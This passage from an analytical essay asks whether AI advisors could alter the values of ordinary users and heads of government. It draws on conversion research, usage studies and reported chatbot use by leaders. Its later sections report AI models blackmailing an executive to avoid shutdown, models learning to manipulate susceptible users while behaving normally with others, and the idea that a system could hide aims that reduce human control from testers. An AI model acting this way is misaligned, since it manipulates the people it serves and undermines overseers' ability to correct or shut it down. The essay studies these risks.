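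New values are even harder for events to discredit than a prophecy is. If a leader comes to care about national glory above everything else, there is no date on which she will learn she was mistaken.

### How often AI conversations touch on values

No study has measured how often AI systems change people's terminal commitments. The nearest evidence concerns how often people hand their moral judgments over to a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, had language models classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

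They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated the risk to value judgments as moderate if a user regularly relied on the chatbot to decide what was right or wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment, for example by saying that he trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

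The table sets these rates beside figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

| What the company's researchers counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | Claude conversations |
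| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | Claude conversations |
| Signs that a user's value judgments had been distorted | None found | Claude conversations |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users in a given week |

The Claude and ChatGPT figures are not comparable because one set counts conversations and the other counts people. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral verdicts every night adds seven conversations a week to the first count but only one person to the second.

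In the conversations about values, people mostly asked the chatbot for judgments about someone they knew, such as whether a partner was manipulating them, whether they themselves had been wrong, or whether to leave. The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without first asking what the user wanted from a relationship, and users seldom pushed back. But most of these conversations didn't escalate, and people came back to ask about the same quarrel again. This looks more like dependence on a confident friend than like gradual conversion.

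Deference to the chatbot as an authority was rarer. Sharma and colleagues grouped 539 conversations with moderate or severe deference. Users most often treated the chatbot as an expert or mentor, and some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The classifier also counted conversations in which users made the chatbot call *them* "Master", so the true number of deferential conversations is smaller. Conversations with deference or strong attachment more often included signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. This fits what sociologists found about bonds with believers, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely both to defer and to be misled.

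The researchers found no distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Someone whose deep values had changed would judge the change by her new values and see nothing to regret. Moon's total converts, asked in the middle of their conversion, would not have reported any harm either.

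The rates are also uncertain because the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Human raters and the model agreed to within one level more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so many "moderate" cases could be "severe" or the other way round. The average also combines subjects with very different rates. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

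In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so training models on such ratings alone might make the problem worse.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

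OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about one weekly ChatGPT user in 1,400. The World Health Organization estimates that about one adult in 222 has schizophrenia, so many of those users would presumably have been unwell without a chatbot. OpenAI's figure therefore does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. To show that chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to find more new cases among heavy users than among similar people who did not use them.

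In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that the term describes a new illness. Some psychiatrists have defined it so broadly that it covers any psychiatric symptom that begins or gets worse after intense use of an AI system. On that definition, an anxious man who sleeps badly after long nights with a chatbot has AI psychosis, although he has not lost touch with reality. They also argue that a person's belief that he is a messiah is not a new kind of delusion just because a chatbot confirmed it.

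They still think that something new may be happening, which they call "existential drift". A person's sense of what is real normally depends on other people, who see the same things and react to them. A chatbot that agrees with everything can make a user feel that he shares a world with someone while his view becomes more and more private, even if he is not delusional or ill. This is closer to a change of values than psychosis is, because a person who has lost touch with what others find important might begin to weigh things differently. But existential drift is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has measured how often it occurs.

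The public picture of AI psychosis, like that of the Unification Church, comes from the most visible cases. Nobody knows how many other people have used chatbots just as heavily without harm.

### When a model is withdrawn or altered

If a religious movement loses its founder, members still have one another and the texts, but a company can withdraw an AI model from everyone on the same day. In February 2023, the makers of Replika removed erotic conversation from their companion app, and users reported that their companions had turned cold or become someone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it as they would a person.

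OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates attachment among users who could choose GPT-4o, because it also counts people on the free plan, who could not. By then users had also begun to campaign together online to save the model, which gave some of them a community of fellow believers that a chatbot alone does not provide.

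These protests show that users were attached to the model, but not that their values changed. People also protest when a television series ends. Researchers could use a model's withdrawal to look for deeper change. If the model had led some users to care about new things, researchers could ask them a year later what they would still give up for those things. No such follow-up has appeared, but Lifton's prisoners mostly went back to their old outlook when the pressure stopped, and perhaps these users would too.

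Altering a model could be more serious than withdrawing it, because users may not notice. Users noticed when the manner of Replika and ChatGPT changed, because they were attached to it. An update that kept the model's warm manner but made it slightly more favourable to military action would be much harder to detect. Bakri told his followers when he changed his theology, which led some of them to doubt him. A president who had relied on an AI advisor for three years might trust the altered version because of the old one's record.

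### A small rate, millions of users and one ruler

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system changes a deep value in one in 10,000 regular users each year, though no evidence supports this or any other rate. Suppose too that it has 100 million regular users, and that 200 heads of government also use it and face the same risk as other users.

| Users | Expected changes in a year | Chance of at least one |
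|---|---|---|
| 100 million members of the public | 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 200 heads of government | 0.02 | 2% |
| One head of government | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Changing 10,000 people's lives would be a real harm, and researchers with access to enough conversations might be able to find them. But these people would be scattered across many countries, and few would have power over anyone outside their families and jobs. The risk to any one ruler is tiny, but over ten years the chance that at least one of the 200 rulers would be changed rises to about 18 percent. That ruler might take her country into a war that nobody else wanted, and the change in her would not show up in an average over millions of users.

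The average rate may also be wrong for her. If something about rulers or the way they use the system raised their risk to one in 500 a year, the chance of at least one case among the 200 would be about 33 percent in a single year. Researchers would find this hard to check, because if they followed all 200 closely for a year and saw no changes, they could rule out only a yearly risk above about 1.5 percent, which is 150 times the rate in the table. At a risk of 1.5 percent, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.985^200, or about 5 percent.

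The calculation also assumes each ruler's risk is independent of the others'. That is reasonable for religious recruiters, who have to befriend people one at a time, but less so for heads of government who all consult the same AI model, because an update that pushed one of them towards a new aim would reach the rest in the same week.

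## How rulers and leaders have changed their commitments

Most people in conversion studies were young and had little power, so their conversions affected few people beyond their family and friends. A king who converted could lose his throne or lead his country to convert too. Nobody has followed a sample of rulers the way Barker followed her workshop guests, so the evidence about leaders comes from historical cases, a few modern scandals and laboratory experiments on power.

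### Why kings converted

The Oxford historian Alan Strathern compared rulers who adopted Christianity with rulers who refused it in *Unearthly Powers* (2019) and *Converting Rulers* (2024). In the introduction to the second book, he defines conversion as publicly announcing a new religious commitment, usually through baptism. A king could meet this definition by accepting baptism in exchange for guns, without changing his ultimate values.

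Strathern identifies three main attractions, which often took effect one after another. The first was diplomatic, military or commercial advantage. According to *Theoretical Equipment*, the book's first chapter, the ruler of Benin asked Lisbon for missionaries in 1514, apparently because he hoped to get firearms. Queen Njinga, who had fought the Portuguese for decades in what is now Angola, accepted baptism in 1656 as part of a peace treaty. Such commitments could be shallow. When promised trading ships failed to reach one part of Sierra Leone, new converts said "that's Christians for you" and sold the clothes the Portuguese had given them.

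Advantages like these usually persuaded a ruler only to tolerate or support missionaries. The second attraction, apparent proof that the new god could heal the sick or win battles, often persuaded him to be baptized. Some rulers treated this help as scarce. Strathern's *Transcendentalist Intransigence* describes a governor in Kongo who in 1491 barred his subordinates from watching his baptism because he did not want them to benefit from it. The third attraction was greater authority at home, since a church could bring literacy, written law and a single religious organization that the ruler controlled.

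Strathern discusses cultural prestige and intellectual appeal separately because they mattered less consistently. In Kongo and Hawaii, he found no convincing evidence that argument or the promise of salvation was decisive, although missionaries' reports are not reliable evidence of what rulers privately thought. But in Kyoto, some high-ranking intellectuals converted after formal debates.

The main deterrent to a ruler's conversion was the risk of losing subjects' loyalty. Strathern thinks this risk was usually greatest when a ruler stopped performing the old rites, not at baptism. The first king of Kongo to accept baptism, in 1491, later returned to his old religion, but his son Afonso founded a lasting Christian dynasty.

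### A warlord who converted

Ōtomo Sōrin, who ruled Bungo on the Japanese island of Kyushu, supported Christian missionaries for about 25 years before he converted. In *Immanent Power and Empirical Religiosity*, Strathern (2020) reconstructs the process mainly from Jesuit letters and chronicles, checking them against Japanese sources where he can.

In 1553 Sōrin gave the missionaries legal protection, which was enough to secure whatever trade or military benefits they could offer, so he did not need to be baptized to get them. Their teaching did not attract him, and in about 1562, after several defeats, he became a Zen Buddhist initiate. But he noticed that he had gained sons, territory, gold and silver since the Jesuits arrived, and during a war in 1569 he turned to the Christian God for help. A year later he invited a leading Zen monk to teach him meditation.

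In 1575 Sōrin's second son refused to become a monk, so Sōrin had him baptized, which made Christianity more respectable among the warrior families. Sōrin's wife, whose family supplied high priests to a major shrine of the war god Hachiman, organized the opposition. From about 1576 Sōrin, who was often ill, began handing the government to his heir. He left his wife for another woman, who was also ill, and arranged for a preacher to instruct her. She accepted baptism and recovered. Sōrin stopped visiting temples, gave up meditation, and in August 1578 was baptized himself.

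Sōrin met several of Lofland and Stark's conditions. He had known missionaries for decades, was living with a Christian, and had moved away from the wife and vassals who objected. But he changed the people around him only after he had begun to give up ruling, the role that made his religion a public matter. Strathern suggests that stepping back from government may have been the only way he could avoid the political problems of converting.

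For most of those years, Sōrin seems to have kept the same goals, including victory, heirs and health, and to have tried the Christian God as another way to achieve them. The best evidence of a deeper change is his response to the Battle of Mimigawa, where his forces lost thousands of men a few months after his baptism. Survivors blamed the defeat on his conversion. By his own earlier reasoning, he should have abandoned a god who did not bring him victory, but he vowed to keep his faith. The main witness, the Jesuit Luís Fróis, had an obvious interest in portraying Sōrin as steadfast, though he also recorded many embarrassing failures for Christianity. Sōrin also had less to return to if he gave up Christianity, because he had already broken with his wife and divided his court.

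### A king who refused

The French thought King Narai of Siam, who reigned from 1656 to 1688, was an excellent candidate for conversion. He was curious about foreign countries, generous to missionaries and often on bad terms with the Buddhist monks. Louis XIV sent him two lavish embassies, which arrived in 1685 and 1687, and Persia sent one in 1686, hoping to convert him to Islam. *Thailand's First Revolution?* (Strathern, 2017) examines why the attempts to convert him failed.

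Narai also had a foreign favourite, the Greek adventurer Phaulkon, who had become the most powerful person at court after the king and helped direct diplomacy with France. Phaulkon understood better than the French that Narai's right to rule depended on upholding Buddhism. Monks had contact with every level of society, and even the king had to bow to them. In secret papers sent to Versailles in 1685, he therefore proposed introducing Christianity by deception and military force. About 600 French troops came with the second embassy.

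Narai never converted, but the suspicion that he might endangered his rule. When his health failed, rumours spread that he was about to become a Christian or choose a successor who would. Phetracha, the commander of the royal elephants, presented himself as the protector of Buddhism. In May 1688 a senior monk led a crowd into the palace, and Phetracha took power while the king lay dying. Phaulkon was executed the following month.

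Nobody knows whether Narai was ever tempted by Christianity, since most of the sources are French and missionaries tended to mistake a ruler's courtesy for religious interest. Phetracha's ambition and resentment of Phaulkon also contributed to the coup. Even so, the case shows how ties to people outside a new faith can discourage a ruler from converting, even without affection. The student left Moon's group because he loved his wife, but Narai had a reason not to convert whether or not he loved his subjects, because they could stop obeying him.

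### Private confidants

Modern heads of state rarely announce a religious conversion, but some have relied on a confidant with spiritual or personal influence. Park Geun-hye, president of South Korea from 2013 to 2017, was 22 when an assassin killed her mother. Choi Tae-min, the founder of a small religious sect, reportedly wrote to her afterwards that her mother had appeared to him in a dream. He became her mentor, and his daughter Choi Soon-sil was her friend for about four decades. In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported finding drafts of presidential speeches on a tablet that it said belonged to Choi Soon-sil, who held no public office.

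Park's bond with the family formed after a terrible loss, and few people close to her could challenge it. In a televised apology, she said she had cut herself off even from her relatives and had let down her guard with a friend who had stood by her. Park had a motive to blame loneliness rather than admit corruption, but testimony from Cho Yoon-sun, her senior secretary for political affairs for 11 months, supports her account of being isolated. Cho told parliament that she had never met Park alone in that time.

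South Korean courts found that Choi Soon-sil had received confidential documents and used Park's power to extract money from large companies. This is good evidence that Choi influenced Park's decisions, but not that she changed what Park ultimately wanted. Choi's father had more opportunity to do that, when Park was young and grieving, but most of the evidence about him is rumour. Choi's own influence ended when it became public. After weeks of mass protests, parliament impeached Park, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017.

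Queen Juliana of the Netherlands met the faith healer Greet Hofmans in 1948, when Juliana's husband, Prince Bernhard, asked Hofmans to treat their youngest daughter, who was nearly blind. Prayer did not restore the child's sight, and Bernhard turned against Hofmans. Juliana kept seeing her, and the two women took part in religious and pacifist conferences at a royal estate. Juliana had a family crisis, a strong bond with Hofmans and, while Hofmans stayed at the palace, frequent contact with her, but she also had a husband who objected.

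Hofmans may have strengthened Juliana's values, because pacifism became important to the queen during their friendship. But Juliana had been interested in religion since at least her student days, so the change was probably closer to alternation than to conversion. In 1956 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a story about the friendship, apparently with Bernhard's help. The Dutch government appointed a commission of three senior statesmen, and Juliana broke off contact with Hofmans on its advice. This does not show that she gave up any of her convictions.

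In both cases the influence ended because other people exposed it, not because the leader changed her mind. This may partly reflect which cases historians can find, since a discreet confidant whose influence never caused a scandal would leave little evidence.

### Friendship as a way to reach the powerful

The Fellowship, also known as the Family, is a Washington-based Christian network that has deliberately sought out powerful people. Abraham Vereide, a Norwegian-born minister, started it in Seattle in 1935 with prayer breakfasts for businessmen. It later became known for the National Prayer Breakfast, which every president since Eisenhower has attended, but much of its work took place in small private groups where politicians could discuss personal troubles with people of similar rank. Doug Coe, who led it for decades, avoided publicity and put friendship and loyalty to Jesus ahead of any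 church's doctrine.

The sociologist D. Michael Lindsay interviewed hundreds of prominent American evangelicals. When he asked lawmakers which ministry had most influenced their faith, they named the Fellowship more often than any other. The journalist Jeff Sharlet, who had lived in one of the Fellowship's houses, argued in *The Family* (2008) that the group used friendships to promote conservative politics and gain access to foreign strongmen. Neither Lindsay nor Sharlet measured whether members' ultimate aims had changed, and many of the politicians were already Christians.

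Charles Colson's story is better evidence of a deep change. Colson had been a ruthless aide to President Nixon. In August 1973, with the Watergate investigation closing in on him, he visited a businessman friend who had recently become a committed Christian. The friend read to him from C. S. Lewis on pride. Coe then brought Colson into a prayer group with Harold Hughes, a Democratic senator who had strongly disliked him. Colson pleaded guilty to obstructing justice in 1974 and served seven months in prison. In 1976 he founded a ministry for prisoners, and he worked for it until his death in 2012.

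Colson told this story in a bestselling memoir, *Born Again* (1976), so the usual doubts about converts' accounts apply. But his nearly four decades of work for prisoners are much stronger evidence than the memoir. His case is limited as evidence about people in office because he had already left the White House, his career was collapsing, and he had lost most of what he might have had to give up for a new life.

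### Power, advice and loneliness

If power makes people listen less, a leader should be harder to convert. Psychologists test this by having people remember a time when they had power over someone, for example, or by giving them a position of authority in a task. Participants estimate a number, see an advisor's estimate, and may then revise their own. A common measure of how far they follow the advice is:

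weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

If a minister thinks a bridge will cost 100 million euros, her advisor says 200 million and she settles on 130 million, the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored him, and a weight of 1 means she adopted his figure.

Kelly See and colleagues reported four studies in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011). People with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. One study used coworkers' ratings of working professionals, so the result does not depend only on laboratory tasks. In the last study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

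Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found a similar effect in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012). Most participants gave more weight to experts than to novices, but those who felt powerful discounted both about equally. Feeling competitive with their advisors helped explain this. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisors, those participants gave experts more weight than novices.

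These results could help explain how someone like Choi Soon-sil can have so much influence. A president who feels she is competing with her ministers may dismiss their expertise, while an old friend with no political career of her own does not seem like a rival. But the experiments mostly concerned factual estimates, and the feeling of power often lasted only minutes. Nobody has shown that powerful people are equally resistant to gradual changes in their values.

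Across eight studies, *Not So Lonely at the Top* (Waytz et al., 2015) found that people with more power felt less lonely, including when the researchers assigned the power at random. This seems to be because power reduces the need to belong. Leaders have a reputation for loneliness, which would make them more open to a new friend, but these findings suggest that power makes them less vulnerable to a group that offers company.

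However, the people in these experiments didn't have the security guards, secrets and public hostility that can isolate a head of government, so Park may have been lonely even if power generally makes people less lonely. Holding office can also make new friendships harder to trust. In *How Power Corrupts Relationships* (2012), Ena Inesi and colleagues found that powerful people were more likely to suspect selfish motives behind favours. This suspicion would protect a leader from flatterers, but it might also make her more dependent on the few people she already trusts.

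### Why leaders hear less bad news

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have little to fear. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to give another participant a message about a phone call from home. Students who believed the news was good were more willing to say so than students who believed it was bad. In a 1987 experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, people hesitated longer before telling someone about a failed test than about a successful one, but only when they thought the other person could see them. They may have worried more about how they would look than about causing pain.

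A boss who controls promotions gives people more reasons to keep quiet. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85 percent recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. Staying silent can be sensible for each employee, because the person who speaks up bears the risk alone while everyone shares the benefit.

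The problem gets worse as a report moves up through an organization. Suppose four officials in turn soften a warning, and each preserves 80 percent of its seriousness. The warning that reaches the leader has about 41 percent of its original seriousness (0.8⁴), although no single official has hidden much.

Punishing one critic can silence many others. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth and collective farming. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, denounced Peng and removed him from office. Officials had already been exaggerating harvests, and Peng's removal gave them more reason to continue while millions of people starved.

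Subordinates may be just as reluctant to tell a leader that she is changing. An official can support a warning about a harvest with figures, but would find it much harder to prove that the prime minister no longer cares about peace.

### Which conditions carry over

The table compares leaders with the converts whom sociologists studied. The comparisons are judgments based on very different kinds of evidence, not measurements.

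| Condition | Compared with the converts studied | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affective bond | Harder to form, but perhaps more influential once it exists | Leaders suspect favours and may need company less, but rely on a few trusted people |
| Personal critics | Weaker | Subordinates withhold bad news, and leaders discount advice |
| Public opposition | Stronger | Subjects, parties and courts can punish a visible change |
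| Intensive interaction | Usually weaker | Official duties bring leaders into contact with many people, though a confidant may live nearby |
| Turning points | Crises are common, but clean breaks are rare | A leader can face a war or a death in the family without leaving office |

The findings on personal bonds therefore seem to apply to rulers and leaders better than those on communal life. Park and Juliana grew close to people who comforted them in a family crisis, much as converts often met believers when their lives were in trouble. But neither moved into a community of believers, and there is no clear evidence that either completely changed their ultimate values. Sōrin and Colson probably did change that deeply, both while giving up power or after losing it.

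A leader still in office therefore seems more likely to undergo alternation than conversion, and the few people close enough to notice might not dare to mention it. Historians would probably miss such changes too. Strathern's cases are rulers who publicly adopted a new religion or whom missionaries openly tried to convert, so they would not include a king who kept his religion but slowly came to want different things.

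## What an AI advisor to a powerful person could reproduce

Park's friend and Juliana's healer visited official residences, where staff could see them come and go. A leader can confide in an AI system on a phone, with no visitor for staff to notice. Several leaders already consult AI systems. Most of the uses they admit to are mundane, and nobody has shown that consulting AI has changed what any of them wants.

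### What leaders have asked so far

In 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri that he regularly asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion". PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* covers the uproar that followed. The headline quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, who feared that relying on chatbots for simple things would lead him to trust them too much. Others worried about state secrets, and his spokesman answered that he entered nothing sensitive. But Kristersson also said he asked the chatbots whether he should be thinking the complete opposite, which might help a leader whose staff seldom contradict him.

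New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, through a freedom-of-information request. He had used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

On 21 October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini to defend having the heads of two investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. According to the answer, the law places both agencies under the president's authority. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that opposition politicians then produced their own Gemini answers, including one that called regular attendance by one of the agency heads inappropriate.

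The answers partly addressed different questions, since a practice can be legal and still make investigators look less independent. Researchers quoted in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) also point out that chatbots can answer identical questions differently. Still, each side got an answer that supported what it already thought. Lee's spokesman said that Lee had taken the same position at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, according to Segye Ilbo's *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*. If so, Gemini's answer supported a view Lee already held rather than changing it.

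Donald Trump's reported use comes closest to a conversation about deep values. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) cites an official who was present as saying that Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. Musk was in the Oval Office at the time. In one exchange, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes from TIME, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious.

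*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok, and that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. The story also depends on unnamed officials. Trump has said only that he uses AI and does not want to say how.

Military officers and senior executives have described similar habits. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said he and the chatbot had become "really close lately". In a 2025 survey for the software company SAP, 44 percent of senior executives at large American companies said they would override a decision they had already planned based on AI insights. SAP sells AI tools, and people's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence of what they do.

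The United Arab Emirates has made the most ambitious announcement. In June 2025 its prime minister said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*). The system was added to federal boards that month, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

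Officials have announced the system's seat in cabinet, but public evidence is lacking on what it has advised and whether it has influenced any minister. An advisor that addresses a whole cabinet is badly placed to convert one person, because every minister hears the same advice and can object to it. A private chatbot on a minister's phone therefore deserves more attention than the official system.

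### Five features that matter

The most obvious thing a private AI advisor offers is constant availability. Kim had to move in with Alice and Merwin before her converts could see her every day. A prime minister who would hesitate to wake a colleague at three in the morning can consult a chatbot instead. This availability reproduces the hourly access that is part of intensive interaction, but not the company of people who have given their lives to a cause.

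A chatbot with stored memory can connect a decision-maker's current crisis with what she confided during the last one, which could make her feel known. Staff often can't offer this continuity, because a private secretary, for example, may change jobs after two years.

An AI advisor also gives a leader privacy from her staff, who can see who enters her office but not what she types. Trump's conversation with Grok stayed out of the news for about ten months, and it came out only because someone else was in the room. The company that provides the chatbot may still have access to such conversations. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that American lawmakers have asked whether providers can keep or read White House prompts. A leader could therefore expose her doubts to strangers who might exploit them while keeping them from friends who would argue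 with her.

Control over summaries and drafts can affect leaders who never open a chatbot. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the British government's AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions about the water industry into themes in about two hours. A minister who reads the result relies on the tool to learn what the public seems to want. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite a more dangerous case, first reported by CNN. American forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship when officials discovered that an intelligence report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

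Drafts written by an AI can also change the opinions of the person who signs them. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. Those who used the assistant argued for that answer more often, and their own opinions shifted towards it afterwards. An opinion about social media is far from an ultimate aim, but a head of government signs far more text than these people wrote.

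Finally, an AI advisor has no rival ambition that the leader can see. It will not run against her for office, for example. Powerful people discount advice partly because they feel they are competing with the advisor, so she may take the AI's advice more seriously than her ministers'. But the AI's owner may have ambitions. House Judiciary Committee Democrats point out that Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, though they offer no evidence that those interests affected Grok's answers.

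### A hypothetical year

A prime minister who has always valued peace above national prestige and who talks to an AI advisor for two hours a day would spend 730 hours with it in a year. A 21-day workshop of the kind Galanter studied contains about 336 waking hours, at 16 a day. She would pass that total in about five and a half months.

The comparison makes her year look more intense than it is. Workshop guests spent nearly all their waking time among believers, and most still did not join. She would spend an eighth of her waking time with the advisor and the rest with people who have other concerns. The total shows only that a busy leader could spend a lot of time with an advisor.

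The table follows her from drafting help to a changed aim. It describes an invented case, not a forecast.

| When | What happens | Condition at work | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | The advisor condenses her papers and drafts her speeches | Less contact with disagreement | An aide who compares the summaries with the originals |
| Month 3 | She asks it about colleagues who oppose her, and it takes her side | Weaker outside ties | A colleague who makes the first move to repair the quarrel |
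| Month 5 | Her father dies during a coalition crisis, and she talks to it late at night | Turning point and affective bond | A husband or old friend she would rather talk to |
| Month 7 | It tells her that her whole career has prepared her to restore the nation | New identity and a single interpretation | Someone who remembers why she entered politics |
| Month 9 | She gives a speech it drafted, promising to recover a lost province | Costly public act | A cabinet that has to approve the text |
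| Month 12 | She would risk a war for the province even if nobody ever thanked her | Changed terminal commitment | Parliament could stop the war, but not the change in her |

The experiments on flattery after quarrels and on personal conversations with chatbots give some support to the early rows of the table. The evidence stops between month 5 and month 7, when the leader has to go from liking the advisor to accepting its account of what her life is for. No trial has shown that happening to a healthy person. Even if each row had a 50 percent chance of leading to the next, only about 3 percent of such leaders would complete all five steps from the first row to the last (0.5⁵).

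The steps could also happen in a different order. A leader who never confided in the advisor might still commit herself to a new aim through speeches it drafted. The new aim need not be worse than the old one, since the same steps could lead a warlike leader to value peace. The objection would then be that she had changed without hearing the case against the new aim, and many people would mind that less if they liked the result.

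### Steering, drift and aims of its own

The table does not show why the advisor kept returning to national greatness. Someone who controls the system might have steered it that way, training might have produced the habit unintentionally, or the system might have been pursuing an aim of its own. Each of these causes would tend to leave different evidence.

Musk has openly tried to steer Grok. According to The New Republic, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk called the answer a "major fail". Days later he announced Grok 4 and promised to retrain it on a rewritten version of human knowledge. House Judiciary Committee Democrats recount that in July 2025, after Musk had changed Grok to prevent "politically correct" answers, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". These Democrats are Trump's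 opponents and were making a case against him, but Grok's posts were public.

So an owner can change a model's apparent opinions quickly, and can badly misjudge the result. In this case, people noticed because the change was crude. A hacker could make a subtler change to a prime minister's AI advisor, and so could her chief of staff, if he writes its standing instructions. One sign that someone was steering the advice would be several leaders who use the same system all moving towards an aim that suits whoever controls it.

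A decision-maker's values can drift under an AI advisor's influence without anyone planning it. OpenAI said that the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had included extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a 2024 study by Marcus Williams and colleagues, language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned manipulative tactics to win approval. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

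Real people may be harder to read than simulated ones, and the study measured approval rather than values. But it suggests that a developer could test a model on a thousand ordinary users and miss how it behaves with a susceptible leader. Leaders would also drift in different directions, because the system would reinforce whatever each of them responded to. One might become more attached to prestige and another to balanced budgets, so an average across all users could show no change.

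The most speculative cause is a system with aims of its own. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him without being told to. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Blackmail also uses fear to change what someone does, without changing their values.

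The experiment is still relevant because it shows models acting to keep themselves running against a decision-maker's wishes. A more patient system might encourage any cause that gave AI systems more access to government or made them harder to switch off. In the hypothetical, the lost province might matter to the advisor only because a war would require handing more decisions to software. A pattern of aims that all reduced human control would be a warning sign, but a capable system might hide it from anyone testing for it.

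### Why some AI safety writers worry

Wei Dai's 2018 essay *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* begins with a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on unfamiliar ones, or on ones altered to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. People formed their values in fairly ordinary circumstances, and an AI system could put them in very strange ones. Even a system that tried to help might come up with a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

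His other problem is deliberate manipulation, where he thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders. An attacker can measure success by whether the target accepts the new values, and can train a system to improve on that measure. Success is much harder to define for a defender, who has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

The comparison with image classifiers is the weaker part of the argument. A classifier judges each image immediately and in isolation, while a person can think about a strange idea for days and discuss it with friends. Research on conversion suggests that strange arguments seldom change people without time and contact with others. The point about attackers is stronger, though success is harder to measure than Dai implies when the target is a terminal commitment. An attacker can find out within a day whether a minister signed an order, but it can take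 months to tell whether she truly wants something new. Attackers would therefore probably learn to influence leaders' actions well before they learned to change what leaders want.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that a dangerous outcome does not require an AI system with goals. Political and religious groups could use persuasive AI to spread their ideology and keep their own members from drifting away from it. If he is right, a loyal colleague might steer a party leader's AI advisor to keep her faithful to the party's doctrine.

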